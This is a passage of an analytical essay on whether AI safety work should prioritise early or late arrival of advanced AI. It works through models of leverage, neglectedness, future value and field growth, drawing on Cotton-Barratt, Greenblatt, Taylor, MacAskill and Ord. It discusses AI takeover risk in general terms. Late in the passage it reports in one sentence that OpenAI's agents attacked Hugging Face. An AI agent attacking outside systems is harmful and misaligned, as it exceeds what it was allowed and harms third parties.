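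This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do afterwards. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so he also tried the opposite extreme, in which work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. Someone who raises the total by 1% today then leaves it 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives, so the size of the future field drops out. What matters is how easy it is to add 1% now. If people have done 100 researcher-years on the soon case and 300 on the later one, an extra researcher-year raises the first total by 1% and the second by a third of that. The formula becomes

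*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S),

and the medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Work on the later case is now worth about half as much again as work on the soon case.

### What the model supports

Cotton-Barratt designed the two versions to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value, with neither better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity to prepare for one case would therefore often be better than an ordinary opportunity to prepare for the other.

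He recommended a mix of separate efforts for different arrival dates rather than one strategy for every date. People preparing for early arrival could work directly on technical problems, such as how to give an AI the right goals. They might also assume that AI will take a particular form, so that they solve the problem for at least some cases. People preparing for later arrival should mainly try to attract attention and future researchers. He also took the results as a weak reason to move some effort towards early arrival. He suspected that people would otherwise neglect it because nobody likes to look foolish. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted them.

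The structure of the calculation is more useful than its numbers, which were rough guesses by a handful of colleagues. Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The first ratio falls from 3.3 to 0.46 if the later case would get only 1.4 times as much work, the lowest estimate, and rises to 9.9 if it would get 30 times as much, the highest. The numbers are also dated, since more than half of his "soon" period has passed.

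He acknowledged that the result also depends heavily on logarithmic returns. If the value of an extra year fell only with the square root of the total work, ten times as much work would reduce it by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 10. The ratio would then be 1.04, which gives early work almost no advantage. Returns can even increase at first. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of routine work. Nobody can finish it with fewer than 1,000 units, so if AI will arrive after 500, one more unit achieves nothing. Someone who thinks that making AI safe is like this, and that early arrival leaves too little time, should prepare for later arrival, however few people are preparing for early arrival.

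How much more work gets done if advanced AI arrives later depends on how fast that work grows. In one online discussion, a commenter estimated that a world with twenty years left might get almost a thousand times as much work in total as a world with five. That would require the amount of work done each year to grow by about 57% a year. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). At those rates, the twenty-year total would be about 9 to 42 times the five-year total. That is still a large difference, and governments and companies could make it much larger by taking up the problem.

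### Work that can wait

Even if the amount of work never grew, people would have a reason to prepare for early arrival first. Someone preparing for advanced AI that arrives in 2045 can begin in 2035, but by then it will be too late to prepare for AI that arrives in 2030.

In 2023, one forum writer imagined a planner who has 500 people and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. If the planner splits them evenly between the two dates and AI doesn't arrive in 2033, all 500 will spend the next ten years preparing for 2043. The later date will then have received 7,500 person-years of work, compared with 2,500 for the early date. To give each date the same total, the planner must put everyone on the early date for the first decade.

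With logarithmic returns, it is possible to work out the best split for any probability. Let *q* be the chance that AI arrives at the early date, *f* the share of the first decade's work that goes to preparing for it, and *k* the amount of work in the second decade as a multiple of the first. An extra year of work is worth *q*/*f* for the early date and (1 − *q*)/(1 − *f* + *k*) for the later one. The best split makes these equal, which gives

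*f* = *q*(1 + *k*),

up to a maximum of 100%. If the field stays the same size, early arrival should get twice its probability. At a 10% chance it gets 20% of the work. If the second decade will see four times as much work as the first, the same 10% chance justifies half of the first decade's work, and if it will see nine times as much, all of it.

This assumes that preparing for one date does nothing for the other, and that work for the later date is equally useful in either decade. The second assumption is wrong for some work. An engineering project that would take a team a year now may take far less effort once AI can do more of it, so waiting can be better. Other work needs an early start. Recruiting takes years to pay off, as in Ord's example, and international agreements may need many steps in sequence. Forethought notes in reply to the argument that people can't always put off work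 for later dates without loss.

In a related argument, Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) holds that it is easier to move from early-date plans to late-date plans than the reverse. A student who thinks an essay is due on Monday when it is due on Friday loses little, but one who makes the opposite mistake may have nothing to hand in. Much early-date work would also remain useful if AI arrives later. Researchers who learn to inspect the inner workings of today's models, or officials who draft domestic AI regulation, have skills they can use for decades. But someone who runs for local office as the first step towards national office, or moves abroad to gain citizenship in a country that matters more for AI, may have achieved nothing if AI arrives in three years.

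But early-date plans can do lasting harm. When Greenblatt argued that they generally have little downside if AI comes later, a reader objected that Anthropic and others have used the prospect of early arrival to justify building more advanced AI themselves. If AI was further off, that work has used up time people could have spent preparing. Cotton-Barratt worried that if many people seem confident that AI is about to arrive and it doesn't, they may lose credibility and find it harder to get attention for the more likely case of later arrival. He thought they could guard against this, presumably by being open about how unlikely they thought early arrival was. Someone who gave up years of training to be ready for early arrival will also take longer to move to a late-date plan.

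### A more familiar world

People preparing for early arrival know roughly which companies, methods and politicians they will be dealing with, while those preparing for 2045 have to guess. Greenblatt gives this as a reason to focus on early dates, and adds that people tend to think more clearly about concrete, near-term situations.

Even a few years is long enough to make a plan outdated. Before the 2024 US election, many people in AI governance had planned for another Democratic administration, and the usual view was that China was about two years behind the United States in AI. By early 2025, Donald Trump was president and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, and many of those plans needed replacing.

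People may also know who will make the decisions without being able to influence them. Delaney suggests that advocates of safety regulation may have better prospects under a later government if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to them. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues didn't expect familiarity to make a large difference. Their median estimate for its effect was a factor of 1.5, compared with 10 for the difference in total work, and one of them thought present work would be less relevant if advanced AI arrives early than if it arrives later.

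### Where the danger lies

Early arrival may also be more dangerous, because people will have had less time to prepare. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, with a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does but only a 3% chance if it arrives later. The overall risk is 8.4%, and 6 percentage points of that come from early arrival. Someone who wants to reduce the risk would then have good reason to concentrate on early arrival, even though it is only 20% likely. Delaney gives this argument for people who think catastrophe is unlikely overall. For them, the typical catastrophe might come with AI that arrives earlier than in 80% of possible cases.

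The argument is weaker for pessimists. If catastrophe is 95% likely after early arrival and 50% likely after later arrival, early arrival is more dangerous, but the danger may be harder to reduce. A moderate improvement in safety methods could make a large difference when the odds are even and almost none when the problem is far from solved. A pessimist may therefore do more good by working on cases where humanity has a reasonable chance. Greenblatt thinks effort usually makes more difference in riskier cases, but he says this depends on his views about how large the risk is and which measures work best.

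Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on early arrival somewhat stronger than the opposing reasons. He tentatively suggests planning around the 30th percentile of a forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, that date is about half as far away as the median. Someone with a median of 24 years would plan for about 12, which is still enough time for a doctorate or a long research project. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, because in principle a person should consider how their work would turn out for every possible arrival date.

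### Whether to take a master's degree

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, a post on the blog Multiplier, applies the argument to someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The blog belongs to the funder Coefficient Giving. The degree would take all of 2027 and 2028. Afterwards it would make the person 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, when the rest of their CV would matter more. Apart from the degree, their effectiveness stays constant.

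If the person assumes transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, the two options are equally good. Starting work now gives them seven years of work, while the degree leaves five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, which is also worth seven. When tlevin replaces the single date with a spread of possible arrival dates, the degree is barely better.

The calculation changes again if the person uses Greenblatt's rough estimate of when important decisions will be made instead of arrival dates. It puts 15% of decision importance before 2029 and 45% in 2029–2036. A student misses the 15%, but the degree adds 40% to their work in 2029–2036, a gain of 0.4 × 45 = 18. That is more than the 15 lost, so the degree is the better choice. The degree makes no difference to their work after 2036.

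Then tlevin weights each period by leverage, counting work before 2029 three times as much as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third as much. The table shows the value of the person's work in each period before and after this weighting.

| Period | Job now | Degree first | Leverage weight | Job now, weighted | Degree first, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 45 | 0 |
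| 2029–2032 | 25 | 35 | 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 28 | 1 | 20 | 28 |
| After 2036 | 40 | 40 | 1/3 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 103 | | 103 | 76 |

With the weights applied, the student gives up 45 to gain 18, so the degree is clearly the worse choice. To break even, the degree would have to double their effectiveness, not just raise it by 40%.

A much smaller weight would also reverse the original result. The degree becomes the worse choice once work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as much as work in 2029–2036, because 15 × 1.2 is 18. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's spread therefore only needs to believe that early work has slightly more leverage to decide against the degree. The weight for the period after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, since the degree has stopped helping by then.

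tlevin took the weights from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and says they could be totally wrong and that the arguments for higher and lower ratios are about equally good. The weights also don't quite match the numbers they multiply. The weight of 3 is for worlds in which AI arrives before 2029, but the 15% covers all important decisions before 2029, including those in worlds where AI arrives later. If the decisions in those later-arrival worlds deserve less extra weight, the average for the period should be below 3, though it could still easily be above 1.2.

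Other assumptions matter about as much. Some of the 15% may belong to decisions made before 2027, which the student couldn't have influenced. If that leaves only 12 points for 2027 and 2028, the break-even weight rises from 1.2 to 1.5. If the degree keeps its full benefit after 2036, the break-even weight rises to about 1.6, even if work in that period counts only a third as much. On the other hand, Greenblatt's spread predates the evidence of faster AI research this autumn. Someone who now puts more than 18% of decision importance before 2029, and takes the extra from the years after 2036, should skip the degree even without weighting for leverage.

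tlevin is on leave from a master's programme and will probably not go back, but doesn't conclude that nobody should take one. In tlevin's view the AI safety field as a whole may already divide its effort roughly as the weighted numbers suggest. A master's degree is also a fairly flexible choice for someone who expects later arrival, because a graduate can use it in many possible worlds if AI hasn't arrived by 2029. Research for a distant date is a riskier investment, since the researcher has to guess what AI will be like by then and many more people may be working on the problem.

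## The case for giving later arrival as much weight or more

Preventing a catastrophe does more good if the future that follows is a good one. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill think people who favour planning for early AI have neglected this. In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, they argue that the arrival date affects how good the future is likely to be, as well as how much anyone can do to protect it.

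### Two ways to help

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish work that makes AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from humanity) less likely from work that makes the future better if takeover doesn't happen, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. They measure the value of a future without takeover, *V*, on a scale from 0, the value of a future after takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. If *p* is the chance of avoiding takeover, the expected value of the future is *pV*. Work that raises *p* by a small amount Δ*p* adds Δ*p* × *V*, and work that raises *V* by Δ*V* adds *p* × Δ*V*.

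The value of each kind of work therefore depends on how the other problem turns out. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.002 if *V* is 0.2 and 0.003 if *V* is 0.3. Someone deciding which arrival date to prepare for needs to know how much they could lower the risk in each case and how good the future would be if they succeeded.

Taylor and MacAskill consider scenarios in which AI R&D becomes fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very probably automates it first, AI improves very quickly, and governments have hardly prepared. People working on safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend it well. By 2035, society has had a decade to get used to AI like today's, and China may be ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. By 2045, China and the United States are about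 equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower in the later scenarios, so people may have time to use human-level AI for safety work before much more capable AI exists.

### How good the future would be

To estimate *V*, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, and that any of four problems would probably prevent such a future. The table shows their estimates of the chance of avoiding each problem if humanity has avoided takeover and the problems in the rows above. The last row is the product of the four estimates.

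| Problem to avoid | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Too few people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
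| Value of the future | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Extreme concentration means that fewer than twenty people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor thinks this is about 50% likely if China gains a decisive lead over every other country, and she puts the chance of such a lead at 10% in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. If the United States leads instead, she puts the chance of a coup at 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. With an 85% chance of an American lead in 2027, the total risk for that date is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%. The total risk is lowest in 2035, because Americans have had time to prepare and China is less likely to lead than in 2045. MacAskill's reasoning is similar.

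The other catastrophes are mainly wars and engineered pandemics. Both authors think a later arrival slightly increases this danger, because the world spends more years with dangerous technology before superintelligence can provide defences.

The third factor is whether enough people hold values that would lead them, after careful thought, to create an excellent future. Taylor worries that in 2027 people would hastily commit to values that aren't quite right. MacAskill's figures are far lower. He gives some weight to the idea that the only people with such values are those already sympathetic to utilitarianism, roughly the view that we should produce as much wellbeing as possible.

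Even people with good values might stop thinking too soon, fall for persuasive but false ideas, or fail to reach agreements with people who want different things. Taylor worries most about AI-driven persuasion if AI arrives late. She also reasons that a society would have to be unusually competent to survive a sudden transition in 2027 without a coup or a catastrophe, which raises her estimate for that date.

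On these figures, a future reached through AI that arrives in 2035 is worth more than one reached through AI that arrives in 2027, by 31% according to Taylor and 56% according to MacAskill. They summarise this as about 30–50%. Both also rate 2035 above 2045, MacAskill by a ratio of about 1.6. Taylor's ratio is about 1.75 rather than 1.93, because her factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 printed in the note.

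Someone who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to lower it by 1.3 to 1.6 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. This assumes the two dates are equally likely. If they thought 2027 was twice as likely as 2035, a reduction of 0.65 to 0.8 points would be enough.

### How far to trust the estimates

Taylor and MacAskill don't trust the numbers much, and Taylor describes most of hers as "illegible guesses". They had expected the future to look better the later AI arrived, and changed their minds largely because they had underestimated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes over time. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They care more about the general point that *V* belongs in the calculation.

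Taylor and MacAskill also agree on the ranking for different reasons. Most of Taylor's gap between 2035 and 2045 comes from failures of reflection and bargaining, while most of MacAskill's comes from people's values. MacAskill sees almost no difference between the two dates in reflection and bargaining, though he is particularly unsure about that factor. If it were the same for every date, 2035 would still beat 2027, but by 19% on Taylor's figures and 30% on MacAskill's.

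The result matters most to people who care mainly about how close the far future comes to the best possible one. Someone who mainly wants to stop people alive today from being killed would rate the three dates almost equally, because the chance of avoiding other catastrophes varies by no more than three percentage points.

People who favour planning for early arrival can accept every figure in the table and still disagree, because the scenarios probably differ more in neglectedness than in how good the future would be. If the safety field has always grown by 10–25% a year, the range Forethought gives for effective altruism, eight more years multiply the total work done by between two and six. With logarithmic returns, an hour of work therefore lowers the risk two to six times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, which easily outweighs a future that is 31–56% better. If the value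 of an extra hour falls only with the square root of the total, an hour lowers the risk just 1.5 to 2.4 times as much in the 2027 scenario, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

### Who should prepare for which date

Taylor and MacAskill accept that early arrival deserves priority for some people. They think work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if advanced AI arrives in two to ten years. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once should plan for the early end of that range, when skilled people will be scarcer than money.

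Funders should plan for dates nearer 2035. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027, because new organisations need time to grow and new researchers need training. If AI arrives later and progress is slow enough, a funder may be able to pay for AI systems that do research as well as humans, and run as many copies as the budget allows.

Waiting has risks for funders too. A footnote in the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* records that committed funding grew from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021. But $16.5 billion of the 2021 total came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022. Governments and other donors may also be spending heavily on the problem by 2035, so each extra dollar would do less.

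Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future after a successful transition focus on arrival dates more than ten years away, such as 2045. This work matters only if humanity avoids takeover, which they think is more likely if AI arrives later. Researchers will have had longer to work on the problem, and slower progress would let people use weaker AI systems they trust to check stronger ones. They think the best counterargument is that today's models may be unusually safe because they learn about human values from human writing, whereas later systems might come from a more dangerous method.

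Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% if AI arrives in 2027 and 80% if it arrives in 2045. The same improvement in *V* is then worth a third more in the later case. That advantage would disappear if people could improve *V* only three quarters as much in 2045, which is quite possible. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, but by 2045 AI development may be led by governments or Chinese companies, which those researchers would find harder to influence.

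Greenblatt has more sympathy for this counterargument than for any other, but he doesn't currently accept it. He disagrees both that a large share of work should go to improving the future beyond preventing takeover and that such work has more leverage if AI comes later, though he is very uncertain about each.

### Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord argues for taking later dates seriously because the arrival date is so uncertain. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, he forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years, which leaves about a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, the same median would imply a chance of less than 1%.

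Ord thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree. Anyone confident in a narrow range of years has to assume that equally capable people with other views are almost certainly wrong, although in a disagreement between equals the other person is right about half the time. Second, the experts' own forecasts are broad. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

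Even Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 covered very different scenarios. He gave a 28% chance that advanced AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% during later terms. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be ignoring 65% of the probability.

In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt, whose median forecast for fully automated AI R&D was then about five years away, said that giving weight to other experts' views doesn't move him much towards later dates. It widens his distribution a little and makes his median somewhat later, but it also raises his probability of very early arrival, because some of those experts expect AI sooner than he does.

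Giving weight to other forecasters' views can substantially change how soon someone expects advanced AI. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 5 years, another has a median of 24, and both assume a constant yearly chance of arrival. The first then gives a 50% chance of arrival within five years, and the second gives 13%. Someone who trusts them equally would average their probabilities, which gives a 32% chance within five years and a median of about 10 years. If the two forecasters take their disagreement seriously, the first should therefore be less hurried and the second more so.

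Ord wrote before this autumn's evidence of faster AI research. By his reasoning, the AI Futures Project's move to 2027 should lead other people to forecast earlier dates, but it doesn't justify a narrow range while informed people still give dates decades apart.

### Projects that take years to pay off

Ord thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or a movement, training students, or rising through a government department. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. But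 Ord chose these examples knowing that they had succeeded, and many new movements and fields fail.

Toby Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close. Many people working on these risks have since told him that the book inspired them. Afterwards he assumed there was no time for another book, but he now thinks this was a mistake. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning, writing and publication, and he sees only about a 1-in-5 chance of transformative AI in that time. The chance of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth.

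That calculation gives the loss from arriving too late, but an author also has to consider what else they could do with the time. Let *q* be the chance that AI arrives within five years, and suppose that immediate work does *L* times as much good in that case as it does if AI arrives later. The book is the better choice only if, when it is in time, it does more than

1 + *qL*/(1 − *q*)

times as much good as immediate work would do with the same later arrival. The table shows this threshold for two values of *L*.

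| Chance of AI within five years | Early work counts the same | Early work counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 |

At Ord's 20%, the book has to be only modestly better, even if early work has three times the leverage. At 50%, close to Greenblatt's view, it has to be four times as good. Ord acknowledges that the extra value of working while the field is small sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. But he points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time once they allow for AI's arrival.

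Planning for early arrival still leaves room for some work that is slow to take effect. Greenblatt himself has argued that people concerned with the long-term future invest too little in community building, including retreats that help newcomers take the problems seriously.

### Hedging and betting

Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival. He compares a minister who picks a comfortable date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as though it won't.

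Ord has the opposite worry about people who already work on AI risk. They can hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify while still preparing for later dates, or they can bet on it by acting as though AI will come early. Ord thinks the field already hedges strongly and may have started to bet, but he isn't sure because nobody can easily see all of its work.

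Betting on when advanced AI will arrive can affect how people behave as well as which projects they choose. Ord argues that someone who takes arrival in 2035 seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please the people now running companies and governments. He adds that they should avoid statements that will discredit them if AI hasn't transformed the world by then, and consider policies that are politically impossible today. Nine years is a long time in this field, since nobody had built a large language model nine years before Ord's essay.

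The field might drift towards betting on early arrival partly because surprising early forecasts attract more attention than later ones. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, suggested that people first correct for this and then decide how much extra weight early dates deserve.

One of Ord's readers doubted that the field hedges well against early arrival. The reader had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment (giving AI the goals people intend) if AI came soon. The best answer the reader knew of was to pause AI development.

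### Playing to your outs

People who think early arrival is nearly hopeless may do more good by working on the cases humanity can still win. Players of card games such as Magic: The Gathering call this playing to your outs. An out is a draw that could still win a losing game, and a player who is far behind should plan for one even if it is unlikely. The forum writer landfish applied the idea to AI risk in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), as a way to stay motivated when the odds look terrible. That post wasn't about arrival dates, but Delaney lists the idea among the reasons to plan for later arrival.

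In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from the AI risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a computer security expert explains why effort may do little for a project that is almost certain to fail. She says effort tends to multiply the odds of success instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against, making them five times better still leaves them at 200,000 to one. A project with a 15% chance of success is much more worth helping.

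The table shows what happens when someone doubles the odds of success.

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 70% | 82.4% | 12.4 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 |

For a pessimist who gives humanity a 5% chance if advanced AI arrives early and a 50% chance if it arrives later, doubling the odds achieves about 3.7 times as much in the later case. That rises to about five to six times if the later future is also 31–56% more valuable, as Taylor and MacAskill estimate for 2035. For an optimist who puts the two chances at 70% and 95%, doubling the odds achieves about five times as much in the early case. The argument favours later arrival only for people who are very pessimistic about early arrival. Even they might prefer early work if the field is so small that the same effort would improve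 the odds several times as much.

*Success without dignity* argues that humanity isn't at the bottom of the curve, and has a real chance of avoiding takeover even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. Even someone who doubts this can have good reason to value early work. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the chance of success after early arrival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is 40%. Doubling the odds of success would then raise the chance by about 3.5 percentage points on average, 35 times the gain if the chance were certainly 0.1%.

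Another difficulty is that card players can work out their outs, the cards that would save them, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive advanced AI. Readers of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* warned that people would mistake the few outs they could think of for all of them, and might justify reckless plans by assuming nothing else could work. The post advises spending most of the time looking for real outs, and warns against planning around an unlikely assumption because it is comforting. Late arrival can be such an assumption. Someone who plans only for late arrival but thinks it 10% likely is abandoning the other 90% of cases, and needs to be very sure those are hopeless.

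Pessimism about early arrival can also make some work more urgent. If humanity would probably lose if AI arrived early, the obvious response is to delay it, and a campaign for a pause has to succeed before AI arrives. One participant in a LessWrong discussion saw plenty of hope if AI takes five to fifteen years, and thought arrival within five years would be very hard to survive but that people should still try.

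### Research that could take decades

A pause in AI development would not be enough by itself, because people would still need a way to make advanced AI safe before resuming. *New cause area* prioritizes a pause if advanced AI is close, but also proposes a project that would take decades. The project would use reprogenetics, the deliberate alteration or selection of the genes children inherit, to produce much more intelligent people, who might be better able to deal with AI.

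A reader of *New cause area* objected that this would take too long, because a child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20–25 years, which is too late if AGI arrives within 15. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026), written in answer to this objection, argues that nobody should be so confident that AGI will arrive within a decade or two. It also suggests that visible progress in raising human intelligence might weaken the motive to build AGI.

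According to *New cause area*, it would be valuable to have a new generation of more intelligent people ready in 40 years instead of 50, even if the median for AGI is under 15 years. With a median of 15 years and a constant yearly chance, there is a 16% chance that AI hasn't arrived after 40 years and a 10% chance that it hasn't after 50. So the chance that AI arrives between those dates, when being ready ten years sooner would make the difference, is about 6%. With a median of 5 years, it is only 0.3%. The case is stronger on a forecast like Ord's, which gives a 10% chance that AI takes more than a century to arrive. But the chance that being ready sooner makes the difference has to be multiplied by the chance that these people would make AI safe, and some of them might build it faster instead.

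Long-term projects can also go unfunded even when every funder thinks they deserve some money. Suppose ten funders agree that a tenth of the field's budget should go to projects that will pay off only after 30 years. If each funds its five favourite projects, and all five are for early arrival, the long-term projects get nothing. Funders can avoid this by checking what others already support. Some researchers may also have nothing useful to offer if AI comes within five years, so they give up little by working on a problem that would matter in 2050.

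Multiplier objects to research for distant dates because the field may be crowded by then and nobody can yet tell what AI will be like. That is a good reason to postpone research on the details of future systems. It is a weaker objection to reprogenetics, because nobody can make children grow up faster.

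## When one more person's work counts most

Whether a person's work is worth more now or in ten years depends on what other people do in the meantime. It is worth less if many others take up the same problem, and more if the person can do a job that would otherwise stay unfilled. Once AI can do safety research, another human researcher might add almost nothing, or might add a great deal by choosing what the AI works on and checking its results. Much of the evidence on these points comes from organisations that fund, train or recruit AI safety workers and have an interest in attracting more.

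### How crowded the field is

About 1,100 people were working full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The author found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The same author's earlier count was 400 people in 2022, which implies growth of about 40% a year. However, the curve that best fits technical staff numbers since 2010 rises by 21% a year. The field would double in about two years at the higher rate and a little over three and a half at the lower one.

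Readers found both undercounts and overcounts. One said their university centre had about 18 technical safety researchers, not the 10 listed. Another thought only a quarter of the 25 people listed at their centre worked on the governance of transformative AI. The count also leaves out academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and their numbers may be growing faster. Machine learning conferences accepted more than 100 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019.

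Funding is growing much faster than staff numbers. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The estimates for thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders sometimes give through one another. The 2026 total includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November.

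If staff numbers grew by 21–40% over the same year, funding per worker rose from about $500,000 to between $1.2 million and $1.4 million. Some of this money pays for computing power, and some covers more than one year. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million, for example, covers two years. Even so, workers are probably becoming scarcer relative to money, so the value of an extra dollar is falling faster than the value of an extra worker.

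Many people want to join the field. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Of the 445 people who applied for policy and strategy, 17 received offers (3.8%). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. MATS has responded by moving to three cohorts a year. By a rough estimate, 2,000–2,500 people across the field will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as were counted in the whole field in 2025.

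One more applicant adds less when many people are competing for places. If a programme would otherwise admit someone almost as good, the person who gets the place adds only the difference between the two, but someone who takes a job that would otherwise stay empty adds the full value of the work. Admission rates alone can't show which case is more common, because a programme may reject most applicants and still struggle to find the people it needs.

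### Whether later work will be less neglected

People who expect later work to add less can point to events in 2026. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the working time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. This was the largest absolute increase in any of the company's major research areas, and it sped up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Some of the time came from new employees and some from researchers who had moved from other work.

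Outside funders also offered support. In September the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years, and in October the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years to study the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund also lists a US government programme that was offering universities grants of about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI.

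Far more money could follow. TNW, a technology news site, describes an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion to give away. Giving away a tenth of that each year would release $37 billion, twenty times the 2026 total for AI safety. Much of it would go to other causes, and the total depends on what the two companies turn out to be worth.

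Public attention has already brought in money and staff time, so an average hour of safety work will probably add less in a few years than it does today. But the new money isn't spread evenly. In December 2025, lukeprog wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that perhaps most of the activities that would help had no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders received no promising applications. Nine months later, after several hundred million dollars of funding, Coefficient Giving was still appealing for founders to take on "critical, basic problems that no one owns". Someone who can start a project on one of these problems may find it just as neglected in 2028.

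The number of people making AI more capable also matters. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* guessed that it grows by 30–40% a year. If it grows by 35% a year and the number of technical safety staff grows by 21%, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers will halve in a little over six years. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If each new generation of AI brings new problems, safety researchers could fall further behind even as their numbers grow.

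A second count in 2027, using the same method but including universities and AI companies, would show how many people this autumn's attention has brought into the field. It would be more useful if it also showed which problems they work on.

### What employers cannot find

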